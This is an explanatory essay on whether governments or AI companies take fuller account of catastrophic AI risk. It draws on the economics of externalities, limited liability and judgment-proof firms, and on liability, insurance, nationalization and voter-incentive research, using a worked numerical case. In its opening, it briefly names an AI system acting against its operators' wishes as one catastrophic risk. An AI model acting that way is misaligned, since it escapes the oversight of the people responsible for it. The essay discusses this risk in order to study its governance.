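# Do states take fuller account of catastrophic AI risk than companies do?

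## Why would a state be expected to take more care than a company?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of the people who run these companies think the technology could do enormous harm, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon or by acting against its operators' wishes. A company that caused harm on that scale could lose everything it owns and still pay for only a small part of the damage. A state, by contrast, is responsible for a whole population, cannot dissolve itself to escape its liabilities, and has to deal with the aftermath whoever was at fault. It therefore seems natural to expect a state to take fuller account of catastrophic risk than a company does, and people who want governments to regulate AI tightly, or to take it over, sometimes rely on that expectation.

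The part of this reasoning about companies is based on roughly forty-year-old economics that has held up fairly well, but the part about states is mostly an assumption.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Exhaust fumes are the usual example, because everyone near the road breathes them while only the driver benefits from the trip. In the 1920s the economist Arthur Pigou argued for a tax equal to the damage, so that polluters would internalize it, meaning they would count it in their decisions as if it were their own cost. Laws, votes or concern for other people can also lead decision-makers to internalize a cost.

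In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, told Filan that when OpenAI sells a product to a customer, the price reflects what those two parties stand to gain and lose, but not the risk to a third person who never agreed to it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) calls this the core policy problem of frontier AI. Weil thinks a tax would be a poor solution because nobody can price a unit of AI risk as they can a ton of carbon dioxide. He prefers liability, which makes whoever causes the harm pay for it afterwards, because the prospect of paying will make them careful beforehand.

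### What a company can lose

Liability gives a company reason to take care only up to the amount it can pay, and only the company pays. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its remaining debts. In Easterbrook and Fischel's example, from *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), a person who buys $100 of stock risks only that $100. The usual defence of the rule is that it helps companies raise money. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, observed that people generally accept the drawback, which is that corporations avoid the full costs of their activities and so take too much risk. The law professor Lynn LoPucki no longer accepts it. In *Against Limited Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), he proposes a federal statute that would make the people who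 control a company liable for the harm it does.

Even without limited liability, a person or a firm can owe more than it has. A party that cannot pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the threat of damages beyond what such a party owns adds no deterrence. For example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

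Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident (which falls as x rises), L the loss if one happens, and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A firm that has to pay for any accident it causes, but owns only y, minimizes x + p(x)y instead. If y is far below L, the firm behaves as though the accident were far smaller. Its limited assets also affect whether it starts the activity at all. An activity that brings a benefit b is worth doing only if b exceeds x + p(x)L, but the firm goes ahead whenever b exceeds x + p(x)y. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The utility may build a plant it should not build, and may then spend too little on safety.

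Shavell found the problem milder where a firm is liable only if it was careless, since a firm that takes due care then escapes liability altogether. This helps little with AI. Weil points out that a standard of reasonable care would require developers to follow only well-established safety practices, and he thinks no one yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that real firms behave this way, and adds that even a rich firm is judgment-proof if the potential harm is large enough. He also notes that care is effectively cheaper for a firm that could go bankrupt, because the money it spends on care is money it might otherwise lose in a judgment. But this effect fades as accidents become less likely, so it matters less for catastrophes. Some legal scholars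 doubt that the judgment-proof problem amounts to much, because they don't see many uncompensated victims. That is a fair objection for ordinary accidents, but there would be no victims to count yet from a disaster that has not happened.

### Catastrophes that a society survives, and the other kind

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. But Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to pay at most around $10 billion, which covers about a thousand deaths at the value American regulators put on a life.

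A catastrophe causes harm on the scale of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars, but institutions survive it. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects. The difference matters because nearly everything that might make a company or a government careful happens after the harm: lawsuits, debts, inquiries and lost elections. Extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit, collect a debt or vote a government out.

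### A worked case

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering an AI project with a 2% chance of causing $20 trillion in harm worldwide. The project would bring $200 billion to the company's country, including $100 billion to the company itself. These numbers are all invented for illustration.

| | The company | A state that counts all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from going ahead | $100 billion | $200 billion |
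| Loss it counts if disaster strikes | $1 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Expected loss at 2% | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| Gain minus expected loss | +$80 billion | −$200 billion |
| Chance of disaster at which it stops | 10% | 1% |

The company goes ahead, whereas the state would stop. The two would also differ on safety spending. Suppose a measure costs $30 billion and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. It would reduce expected harm to the world by $200 billion but expected harm to the company by only $10 billion, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

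The company's $1 trillion value is plausible. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public for the first time, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports an expected value above $1 trillion. Anthropic has much less money on hand, $131 billion according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. After a disaster, a company's shares might be worth almost nothing, and victims would collect far less than the $1 trillion its owners had lost.

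Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. In fairness to Anthropic, such a filing is meant to meet a company's legal duty to warn people who might buy its shares. In the worked case, those people can lose $1 trillion between them, but no one has to write a comparable document for the people who would bear the other $19 trillion in losses.

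Lawyers have proposed ways to increase the loss that a company takes into account. Friedman would make the other frontier AI firms pay whatever a bankrupt one could not. Four such firms, each worth $1 trillion, would together have $4 trillion at stake, for an expected loss of $80 billion. Since that is less than the $100 billion gain, even a company that counted its rivals' losses as its own would take the risk.

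Weil would have courts award punitive damages for near misses, where an AI system causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster. In his example, 100 people in a drug trial each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the court finds that the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives an extra $20 million. The equivalent sum in the worked case is $400 billion, which the company could conceivably pay. But if only one such project in ten produced a near miss that reached a court, the award would have to be $4 trillion to make up for the other nine, and the company would again be judgment-proof. Weil concedes that his scheme does not work well if near misses are unlikely.

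Both proposals also need a legislature or a court to adopt them, so someone who distrusts companies and relies on liability instead still needs a state to act sensibly.

### What else holds a company back

Concern for its reputation also restrains a company, as liability for damages does, but Trout's review suggests that it does so mainly when the victims are customers. A customer whose power tool malfunctions can buy the next one elsewhere, while an injured bystander has no purchases to withdraw. Reputational damage can also spread from one firm to others. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to public backlash against the industry and sweeping regulation. Every company therefore has a reason not to cause such an incident, but it would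 bear only part of the reputational damage. The rest would fall on other companies, which is another externality.

The filing also lists the possible loss of key staff as a business risk. Researchers who think their employer is reckless can leave, so a company that depends on them has some reason to listen to them. It is hard to say how much this restrains companies, and researchers who leave may join a rival that is no more careful.

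Insurance could make a company take more care, because an insurer that stood to pay for a disaster would want to know how the company behaves and could refuse to cover it. Weil favors compulsory insurance because it brings in a more cautious decision-maker. It has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has no reason to insure itself against losses it would never pay. But in Shavell's model, if insurers cannot observe how much care a company takes, compulsory full coverage leads the company to take none, since its premium is the same either way. Anthropic also says in its IPO filing that catastrophic losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The hope of a government bailout further weakens the incentive to take care, because a company that expects a rescue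 has even less to lose.

A company's founders would die in an extinction like everyone else. Weil granted this to Filan, but he doubted that anyone gives their own death as much weight as eight billion deaths should have. Founders' convictions could lead them to take more care than self-preservation would. Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company in large part to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, a special class of shares will let them largely run the company for as long as they like. People in that position could choose to take account of a great deal of harm that the law would never make them pay for.

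But Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own. Competition weakens people's convictions. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, saying that he dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that both would happen whether he took part or not.

### The premise about the state

The right-hand column of the table describes a state that counts all the harm, including harm to foreigners and to people not yet born. This state acts as a single careful decision-maker that has a decent idea of the risk and is willing to act on it.

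Even if states count more of the harm than companies do, they won't necessarily take more care, because the state also has more to gain. With $200 billion to gain, the state stops only if it counts at least $10 trillion of the harm, which is half of the total. The company, with $100 billion to gain, would stop if it counted $5 trillion, or a quarter. A government that counted 40% of the harm would therefore go ahead with the project, while a company whose founders counted 30% would not.

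A state's decisions are also made by individual officials. The official who approves the project does not personally lose $400 billion, and the legal scholar Daryl Levinson has argued that governments respond to political consequences, not to money leaving the treasury. Officials also may not know the odds. Friedman thinks that AI companies generally have more expertise and resources than their regulators, and that the technology may have moved on by the time regulators understand a system.

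Few writers defend in detail the premise that a state would take more care than a company. Shavell doesn't defend it, but lists safety regulation among several remedies and adds that its value depends on the regulator's ability to devise good rules.

One participant in an online discussion among people worried about existential risk made a more direct argument. The participant proposed that the US government ban private companies from building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do), hire their staff, and run a single project of its own. The participant reasoned that companies competing for AGI put capabilities ahead of safety because the winner takes all, while a government agency would have fewer rivals and could spend more of its time on safety. The participant also thought governments were more inclined than companies to care about externalities,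 and attributed governments' inaction to ignorance.

A sceptic replied with three worries. Nationalization, the transfer of ownership or direct control of AI development from companies to a state, could bring far more money into the technology, since the US government spends about $6 trillion a year and Google's parent company about $0.2 trillion. It could also turn a race between companies into a race between nations, perhaps a violent one. Finally, the sceptic thought the government cared and knew much less about existential risk than the leading companies did. But the sceptic granted that governments have better incentives than companies to limit harm to their own populations, and might one day employ as many people who understand the danger.

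This is a real concession from a sceptic, but it is narrower than the premise. It covers only a government's own population, whereas the worked case counts harm worldwide. It also concerns the government's incentives, and the sceptic's complaint was that the government was not acting on them.

Other supporters of public control say less about how a state would behave. Cassel, in *Sam Altman wonders*, quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying tentatively that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues more firmly, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and saying it can't stay in the hands of oligarchs. That is a reason to take AI away from its present owners, but it doesn't show that a state would handle it more carefully, since companies can be reckless without states being any better. Adam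 Thierer, who opposes government control, sees the same argument for it coming back with every major technology in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Regulator, owner, competitor

"The state" can also mean different things in this debate. As a regulator, it leaves AI development to companies but sets the terms through safety rules, compulsory insurance and the power to forbid a project. The economist Alex Tabarrok is among the critics of regulation, and Shavell identified a gap in it that would exist however competent the regulator was. Safety rules make a firm take precautions but don't charge it for the risk that remains, so it may still start a project it shouldn't. In the worked case, a regulator that required only good precautions could license the project.

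When the state owns an AI project, it runs the project and collects the gains, and nobody oversees it as a regulator oversees a company. Weil notes that tort law and most administrative regulation start to break down if AI is nationalized. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for a halfway arrangement, golden shares, which would give a government a veto when public safety is in danger. But governments can also use control for purposes other than safety. Cassel relays a report that the US War Department threatened Anthropic with a kind of "soft nationalization" to make the company accept the government's terms for military contracts.

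States also compete with each other, whether they regulate AI companies or own them. This competition can undo the result in the table even for a government that counts all of the harm. If a rival country will run the same project at the same risk unless it loses the race, stopping at home saves none of the $400 billion and gives up $200 billion. Even a conscientious state might therefore go ahead, for much the same reason that Musk did.

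## Does a large public bill make a government careful?

When a disaster costs more than the people who caused it can pay, the government usually pays for much of the response. It rescues people, funds relief and perhaps compensates victims, while collecting less tax from a damaged economy. Together, these costs are its fiscal exposure to the disaster. A government with a large fiscal exposure seems to have a good reason to prevent disasters, even if its officials care only about the budget.

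A government can also pay far more than a company, because it can tax and borrow. The law professor Lawrence Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability* (2007), points out that taxpayers, unlike shareholders, have no limited liability. They must fund whatever the government owes and can escape only by moving away, whereas shareholders can sell at any time. Rosenthal thinks this is rather unfair to taxpayers, but it means a public bill can keep growing long after a company would have gone bankrupt.

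The coronavirus pandemic gives some idea of how large the public bill can get. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress, and its *COVID-19* (2025) puts federal relief at about $4.65 trillion. GAO had counted $4.2 trillion in spending by the end of January 2023. The $16 trillion estimate of what the pandemic cost the United States covers the loss to the whole country. Dividing federal relief by that loss suggests that the treasury paid roughly 30 cents for each dollar of harm. This is only a rough illustration, partly because relief transfers money between people and partly because the relief figure leaves out lost tax revenue.

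Suppose that all $20 trillion of harm in the worked case fell on one country, and that its government again paid 30%. The bill would be $6 trillion, which at a 2% risk gives an expected bill of $120 billion, six times what the company expects to lose. The government would buy the $30 billion safety measure that the company turned down, since halving the risk would save it $60 billion.

A government may have to pay for a disaster even if a private company causes it. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments cannot credibly promise to refuse relief to the victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry fail. A government that expects to pay for a company's mistakes has a reason to make the company more careful.

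### Dollars and votes

Daryl Levinson challenged this kind of reasoning in his 2000 article *Making Government Pay*. He was writing about what governments pay when they violate people's constitutional rights or take their property, but his argument applies to any public bill.

Damages deter companies because they reduce the profit that managers want. Government officials instead keep their jobs by winning votes, and taxpayers fund the damages. A payment therefore influences officials only if it loses them political support, and even then they will weigh that loss against any support the harmful policy brings them. In Levinson's example, a city randomly searches young men in high-crime areas. The city might have to pay the men a great deal, but its leaders might still gain more support than they lose because the policy is popular.

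A government that has to compensate victims may still adopt harmful policies, even when voters care only about money. In an example that Rosenthal quotes from Levinson, a regulation gives six out of ten citizens a benefit of $2,000 each and costs the other four $4,000 each, for a total of $12,000 in benefit and $16,000 in harm. The government compensates the four losers in full by taxing all ten citizens $1,600 each. The six winners are still $400 ahead, so they vote the regulation through. Levinson also thought compensation could make such policies more common, because victims who expect payment have less reason to fight them.

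He also found an inconsistency in the usual argument for making governments pay for property they take. According to this argument, a government that could take land for free would ignore the owner's loss and take too much. But the argument also assumes that the government will take full account of the benefits of a project such as a new road, even though most of them go to drivers rather than the treasury. If officials ignore costs that don't appear in the budget, we would expect them to ignore benefits that don't appear there too. If they instead care about those benefits because voters enjoy them, they may also care about harm they don't have to pay for.

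In the worked case, a treasury that counted only its own share of the harm would also count only its own share of the gain. Suppose it collects 25% of the project's $200 billion gain in tax. It would compare $50 billion in revenue with an expected bill of $120 billion, and refuse. That is the right decision, even though the treasury counts less than a third of the harm. If half of the harm fell abroad, the expected bill would be $60 billion and the treasury would still refuse, though only just. If three quarters fell abroad, the bill would be $30 billion and it would go ahead.

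Officials who counted the country's whole $200 billion gain but only the public share of the harm would go ahead even if all the harm fell at home. Before a disaster, this is probably the most realistic of these cases, since voters can see the growth and nobody has suffered the harm yet.

### Rosenthal's reply

Rosenthal was a senior official in Chicago's city government when he first read Levinson, and he agreed with much of the argument. He had been deleting from legal briefs the claim that heavy liability might make cities give up policing, because no politician would ever propose that. But he couldn't reconcile the enormous resources Chicago devoted to avoiding payouts with Levinson's view that payouts don't predictably hurt politicians.

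He answers that payouts take money away from whatever politicians would rather fund. A city that loses a lawsuit must raise taxes, borrow, or spend less on something else, and any of these will annoy somebody. It also gets little gratitude, since people who win lawsuits tend to think the city owed them the money. Politicians of every party therefore have a reason to spend something on preventing losses.

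Rosenthal's main evidence is that the federal government and forty-nine states have passed laws that protect them from many lawsuits. Trial lawyers lobby against these laws. Rosenthal knew of no organized group that had lobbied for them, except groups that elected officials controlled, so he infers that politicians themselves wanted them. He also mentions a federal law that made states pay damages for infringing patents. Patent holders had been influential enough to get this law through Congress, which was committing the states' money rather than federal money. After the Supreme Court struck it down in 1999, they failed to get state legislatures to accept the same liability at their own states' expense.

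This is good evidence that officials dislike paying, but weaker evidence that they prevent harm. An immunity law removes the government's liability without reducing the harm. Some of Chicago's spending was also meant to avoid payouts, since the city employed risk managers but also a legal department that fought claims vigorously.

Rosenthal also concedes a good deal to Levinson. Politicians can't spend the money for prevention on anything else, so prevention has a political downside too. If a city spends more on investigating police misconduct, it can hire fewer officers for the streets, which may lose its leaders more votes than the lawsuits would. He concludes that governments will take more care if they have to pay for harm, but not necessarily the right amount.

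His remark about policing is also relevant to AI. A private firm may leave a business when liability makes it too expensive, whereas a city keeps its police force and pays. Leaders who saw an AI project as similarly essential might respond to a large potential bill by adding precautions, without considering whether to stop. In the worked case, even with the $30 billion safety measure, the project would do $200 billion of expected harm for a gain of $200 billion, so the cost of the measure would make it a net loss.

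Even Weil (2024), a prominent advocate of liability, doubts that it works on governments. *The limits of liability*, his post for the Institute for Law and AI, calls it a weak tool for influencing officials because they respond more to political incentives than to economic ones. Sovereign immunity also prevents victims from suing the US government for damages unless it consents. Weil therefore expects liability to do little to restrain officials, even if AI is not nationalized and they use systems built by private companies. He thinks other safeguards, such as AI systems designed to follow the law, will probably be necessary.

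### A rare and enormous loss

Rosenthal thinks the incentive to prevent losses is clearest when prevention is cheap, the injury is likely, and the effect on the budget is large. Police misconduct in a big city can meet these conditions. New York paid plaintiffs some $70 million for it between 1994 and 1996 and had good reason to expect more claims. The worked case clearly meets only the budget condition, because the safety measure costs $30 billion and the chance of disaster without it is 2%.

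A short time horizon weakens the incentive further. Suppose the 2% risk is spread evenly over twenty years. The chance of a disaster in any four-year term is then 0.4%, and the expected bill for that term is $24 billion. Halving the risk would save $12 billion within the term, so a government that looked no further ahead would reject the $30 billion safety measure, just as the company did. Rosenthal answers a similar objection by arguing that most politicians plan long careers and may still be in office when payment is due. That argument is reasonable for a lawsuit that takes five years, but it is weaker for a disaster that might be fifteen years away.

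The size of the bill also does less to make a government careful than one might expect. No government could pay $6 trillion from a single year's budget, so it would borrow most of the money. At 4% interest, borrowing the full amount would cost $240 billion a year. Rosenthal is right that debt takes money from future budgets, but many of the politicians who approved the project would have left office by then.

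Disaster relief also differs from a court judgment because politicians control who gets the money. This matters for Rosenthal's theory because he says that officials like to control how public money is paid out, if only to take the credit. Congress passed six relief laws during the pandemic, and according to GAO the money was for people, businesses, the health care system, and state and local governments. Some voters may reward politicians for relief, so politicians could welcome part of the bill.

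Governments may be unable to refuse disaster relief, as Trout argues, but they have some choice about how much to pay. In 1947 a cargo of fertilizer exploded in the port of Texas City, and the Supreme Court later held that the federal government was immune from the resulting claims. Congress felt obliged to compensate the victims anyway, which supports Trout's view, but it capped each claim at $25,000. Rosenthal reports that the government paid $17.1 million in total, while estimates of the losses ran from $300 million to several billion dollars. The payments covered less than 6% of even the lowest estimate.

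Paying a huge bill for one disaster doesn't guarantee better preparation for the next. Congress provided $4.65 trillion for pandemic relief, yet in July 2025 200 of the recommendations from GAO's work on the pandemic were still open. GAO said these might help the government prepare for and respond to future emergencies. Some may be minor or not worth the cost, so the number doesn't prove negligence.

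On Levinson's view, a bill of any size hardly matters to officials until it loses them votes, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet hasn't lost them any. But his view also allows for a government that is more careful than its potential losses would justify. If voters are frightened of AI, officials have a reason to act even if no public money is at stake. Rosenthal accepts that governments sometimes spend too much on small risks because of such political pressure, and not because they might have to pay.

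### The insurer of last resort

Governments sometimes formalize their exposure by acting as the insurer of last resort, covering losses that private insurers can't or won't. The US government has done this for terrorism and nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to carry private insurance, committed the government to covering a further layer of losses, and capped total liability. Congress later replaced most of the government's layer with a pool that reactor operators would pay into after a serious accident.

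Trout gives several reasons why a government might want such a scheme. It makes the law more predictable and insurance more affordable, which helps the industry grow. If companies pay in beforehand, the government has less to pay afterwards. The scheme can also reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will cover the losses.

He thinks the nuclear scheme reduced moral hazard crudely at best. The government set the fee for its cover by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by improving training or maintenance.

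Insurance with a fee like this can give a company less reason to take care than no insurance would. In the worked case, the uninsured company had $1 trillion to lose, so the safety measure saved it $10 billion in expected losses. If the government took over all of its liability for a flat fee, the measure would save it nothing in damages. Nuclear operators still had to take care despite the crude fee, because they also had to satisfy a safety regulator. Without such a regulator, an AI developer with cheap public insurance might be free to be careless.

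Trout therefore wants AI developers to pay a fee that depends on the risk. Any developer who trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power (adjusted for how efficiently the software used it) would have to pay the fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and would survey experts, including the developers, to estimate how likely those disasters are.

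Developers would have an obvious reason to understate the risk. Trout would address this partly with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer it. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 30% of them put the chance of some disaster above 1%, but on average they had predicted that only 15% would, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do, so each expert should expect their own honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly therefore gives each expert the best expected score, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest too.

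Most of the people surveyed would be independent experts with nothing to gain from lying. The agency could also ignore a developer's own estimates when setting that developer's fee. A developer then couldn't lower its own fee by lying, and reporting high risks would raise its competitors' fees. The agency would fine developers heavily for colluding and would reward whistleblowers. Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research, with more public money for projects that several developers chose to support.

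If the survey produced the right answer, the fee in the worked case would be $400 billion, and the company would abandon a project worth only $100 billion to it. To bring the fee down to $100 billion, the company would have to cut the risk to 0.5%. Such a fee is close to the tax on AI risk that Weil thought nobody could price. Trout doubts that Weil's punitive damages would do much for safety, because companies might consider it a safer investment to hire good lawyers than to reduce the risk.

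The survey is an ingenious way to get honest estimates, but they can still be badly wrong, especially about a kind of disaster that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. For the scheme to work, the government must also be willing to charge the full fee. If three quarters of the harm fell abroad and the government charged only enough to cover its own expected bill, the fee would be $30 billion, and the company would pay it and go ahead. Legislators who wanted the project's gains might prefer that outcome, and on Levinson's argument the prospect of a future public bill wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

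### When there is no treasury left

Trout says in a footnote that the financial reason for such a scheme doesn't apply to existential risks, because governments are judgment-proof against them too. He is right, at least about extinction, which would add nothing to a government's expected bill.

Suppose the disaster in the worked case, if it happened, had a one in ten chance of killing everyone and otherwise cost the government $6 trillion. The expected bill would fall from $120 billion to $108 billion, because the government would pay nothing if everyone died. A government that cared only about its budget would therefore regard the more dangerous project as cheaper.

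The difficulty also arises in disasters well short of extinction. The US government now spends about $7 trillion a year, so compensating victims for the full $20 trillion would take nearly three years of its entire spending. It could spread the cost over decades, which no company could do, but a disaster that ruined the economy would also ruin the government's ability to tax and borrow. A government could still charge developers for the risk of extinction, but its officials would have to do so out of concern for the people who would die, since they would have no budgetary reason to.

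### What a treasury gains from AI

Public finances can also push a government to take risks, because it needs growth. The *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, projects public spending and tax receipts over the next 50 years. William Ellis, an economist at the think tank IPPR, responded that ageing, climate change and weak productivity would put pressure on the public finances for decades. A technology that made workers much more productive would relieve some of that pressure, and a finance minister would be reluctant to slow it down.

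The gains are also likely to come sooner than the losses. Suppose the $50 billion in tax from the worked case arrives within four years, while the risk of disaster is again spread over twenty. The treasury's expected loss over twenty years is $120 billion, so it should refuse the project. But if it looks only four years ahead, it counts just $24 billion in expected losses against the $50 billion in tax, and the project looks like a good source of revenue.

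Governments do have ways of looking further ahead, such as the OBR's 50-year projections. But in IPPR's *OBR fiscal risks report* (2026), Ellis complained that Britain's fiscal rules penalize investment and reward short-term headroom, which is room to spare under the government's own borrowing limits. Ellis was arguing for investment, so he had a reason to stress this fault. If he is right, the rules encourage ministers to neglect even ageing, which is far easier to predict than an AI disaster.

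A government that relied on AI companies for much of its revenue would have more reason to prevent an accident that shut them down, because it would lose that revenue as well as having to pay for relief. But it would be certain to lose the same revenue if it shut the companies down as a precaution.

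## Do elections and personal stakes make political leaders careful?

If officials respond to votes rather than money, as Levinson argued, voters could still make a government careful. Leaders who want to keep their jobs would try to prevent disasters if voters rewarded them for prevention or punished them when disasters happened. Leaders also have personal reasons to care, since they could lose their reputation, money or lives in a disaster.

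### What voters reward

The best-known evidence comes from American floods, storms and droughts. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in about 3,100 counties. They separated relief, paid after a disaster, from preparedness spending on things like flood control and earthquake planning. They then used regressions to test whether the president's party did better in a county after the county received more money of either kind, comparing each county with itself over time and controlling for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

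Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Relief seemed to win votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it helped local governments clear debris.

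Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with about $49 million less damage in the following cycle, or a little over $7 per dollar spent. They put the total value of each dollar at about $15, after allowing for interest and wear, because flood defences keep working for years. This is an average, and the next project might return less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. Still, from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

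The $30 billion safety measure in the worked case would prevent $200 billion of expected harm, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent. If Healy and Malhotra are right, American voters gave presidents no reason to pursue such returns, even for hazards as familiar as floods.

### Do voters want prevention?

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters want prevention but hear little about it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, they explained the difference between prevention and relief, warned that more spending might mean higher taxes, and asked which the government should put first. Respondents chose prevention over relief by 69% to 20%, with strong majorities even among Trump voters and people who distrusted the government. Prevention also stayed well ahead after respondents read ten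 reasons to put relief first.

Neither survey used a random sample, and people can tell a pollster they favor prevention without giving anything up. Gilens and colleagues tried to address this concern by looking at real votes. They found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures, and that a poll taken before one of these votes closely matched the result.

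But a ballot measure asks people directly about prevention, which a presidential election seldom does, so both findings could be right. Voters may approve of prevention when asked about it, but choose a president without knowing what either candidate has done about it. Healy and Malhotra couldn't test this explanation properly because they had no measure of media coverage.

Politicians may also misread the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment on state legislators and the public, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators are still more willing to spend on relief. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short thinks officials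 should feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. He may be right, but a leader who took this advice would have to claim credit for preventing a disaster that never happened.

### Why a careful leader might look suspicious

Voters who want prevention may still have a good reason to vote against a politician who provides it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) mathematically models elections in which only politicians know their own motives. Voters in the model are fully rational and know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect most incumbents and would punish one who spent more.

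Suppose, as a simplified example, that 80 out of 100 politicians are honest and 20 are corrupt. The corrupt ones always propose a flood barrier, because their friends will get the contract. The honest ones propose a barrier only when their town needs one, which is a tenth of the time, so 8 of them do. Voters can't tell whether their town needs a barrier, but 20 of the 28 politicians who propose one are corrupt, so anyone who proposes one is probably corrupt. Voters then have good reason to remove that politician, and an honest politician who wants to stay in office won't build a barrier even when the town needs it.

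Voters seem to be suspicious of policymakers' motives for preventing disasters. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that voters are less likely to support spending on prevention if policymakers seem to benefit from it.

A leader who proposed strict rules for AI could face the same problem. Large companies can afford a costly licensing process more easily than small ones, so voters might suspect the leader of favoring the largest developers. If the leader proposed nationalization, voters might suspect a grab for power. They might not be able to tell whether the leader sincerely feared a catastrophe or wanted control of the technology, since either kind of leader could give the same speech.

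### Impatience or doubt

Voters might also reject prevention because they care less about the future. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested this in 2008 with an online experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008) gives three reasons why people might discount a distant benefit: they may be impatient, pay the future less attention, or doubt that the benefit will ever arrive.

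Participants in the experiment read about a reform of Social Security, the American public pension system. The reform would raise taxes and cut benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax increases and cuts later. Some participants read that the crisis would come in five years without the reform, and others that it would come in forty. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among those who read the five-year version.

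Doubt about whether the reform would deliver what it promised explained most of the difference. The delay mattered only to people who had little trust in government. It also mattered significantly less to people who had read that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Jacobs and Matthews report little evidence that impatience was a significant cause.

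Healy and Malhotra's results are also evidence against voter impatience, though it is weaker. Voters did not reward preparedness projects more when they began and ended within one presidential term. But Jacobs and Matthews point out that the timing in that study varied by only about two years, which may be too little to show an effect.

A well-designed policy can reduce doubt, which is fairly good news for anyone who wants governments to plan ahead. In follow-up studies described in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013), Jacobs and Matthews found Americans more willing to pay higher taxes if the money went into a trust fund reserved by law for one purpose. Trout's plan to spend AI developers' fees on safety research might gain support in the same way.

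AI safety is harder for voters to judge than bookkeeping, however, because experts disagree about which precautions would work and there is no track record to go by. Voters can see the pensions that a pension reform produces, but if a government required AI precautions and no disaster followed, they couldn't tell whether the precautions had worked or the danger had never been real.

### Blame that comes too late

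A politician's electoral horizon is the period before the next election, when results affect their chance of winning it. Even if voters were sure to punish a leader for an AI disaster, they could do so only if it happened before the leader left office.

Suppose a leader in the worked case expects blame only if the harm comes while they are still in office, and thinks any harm has a 25% chance of coming that soon. This would fit a leader with five years left in power and a risk spread evenly over twenty years. The leader then counts the $400 billion of expected harm as $100 billion. The project brings the country $200 billion, so the leader lets it proceed.

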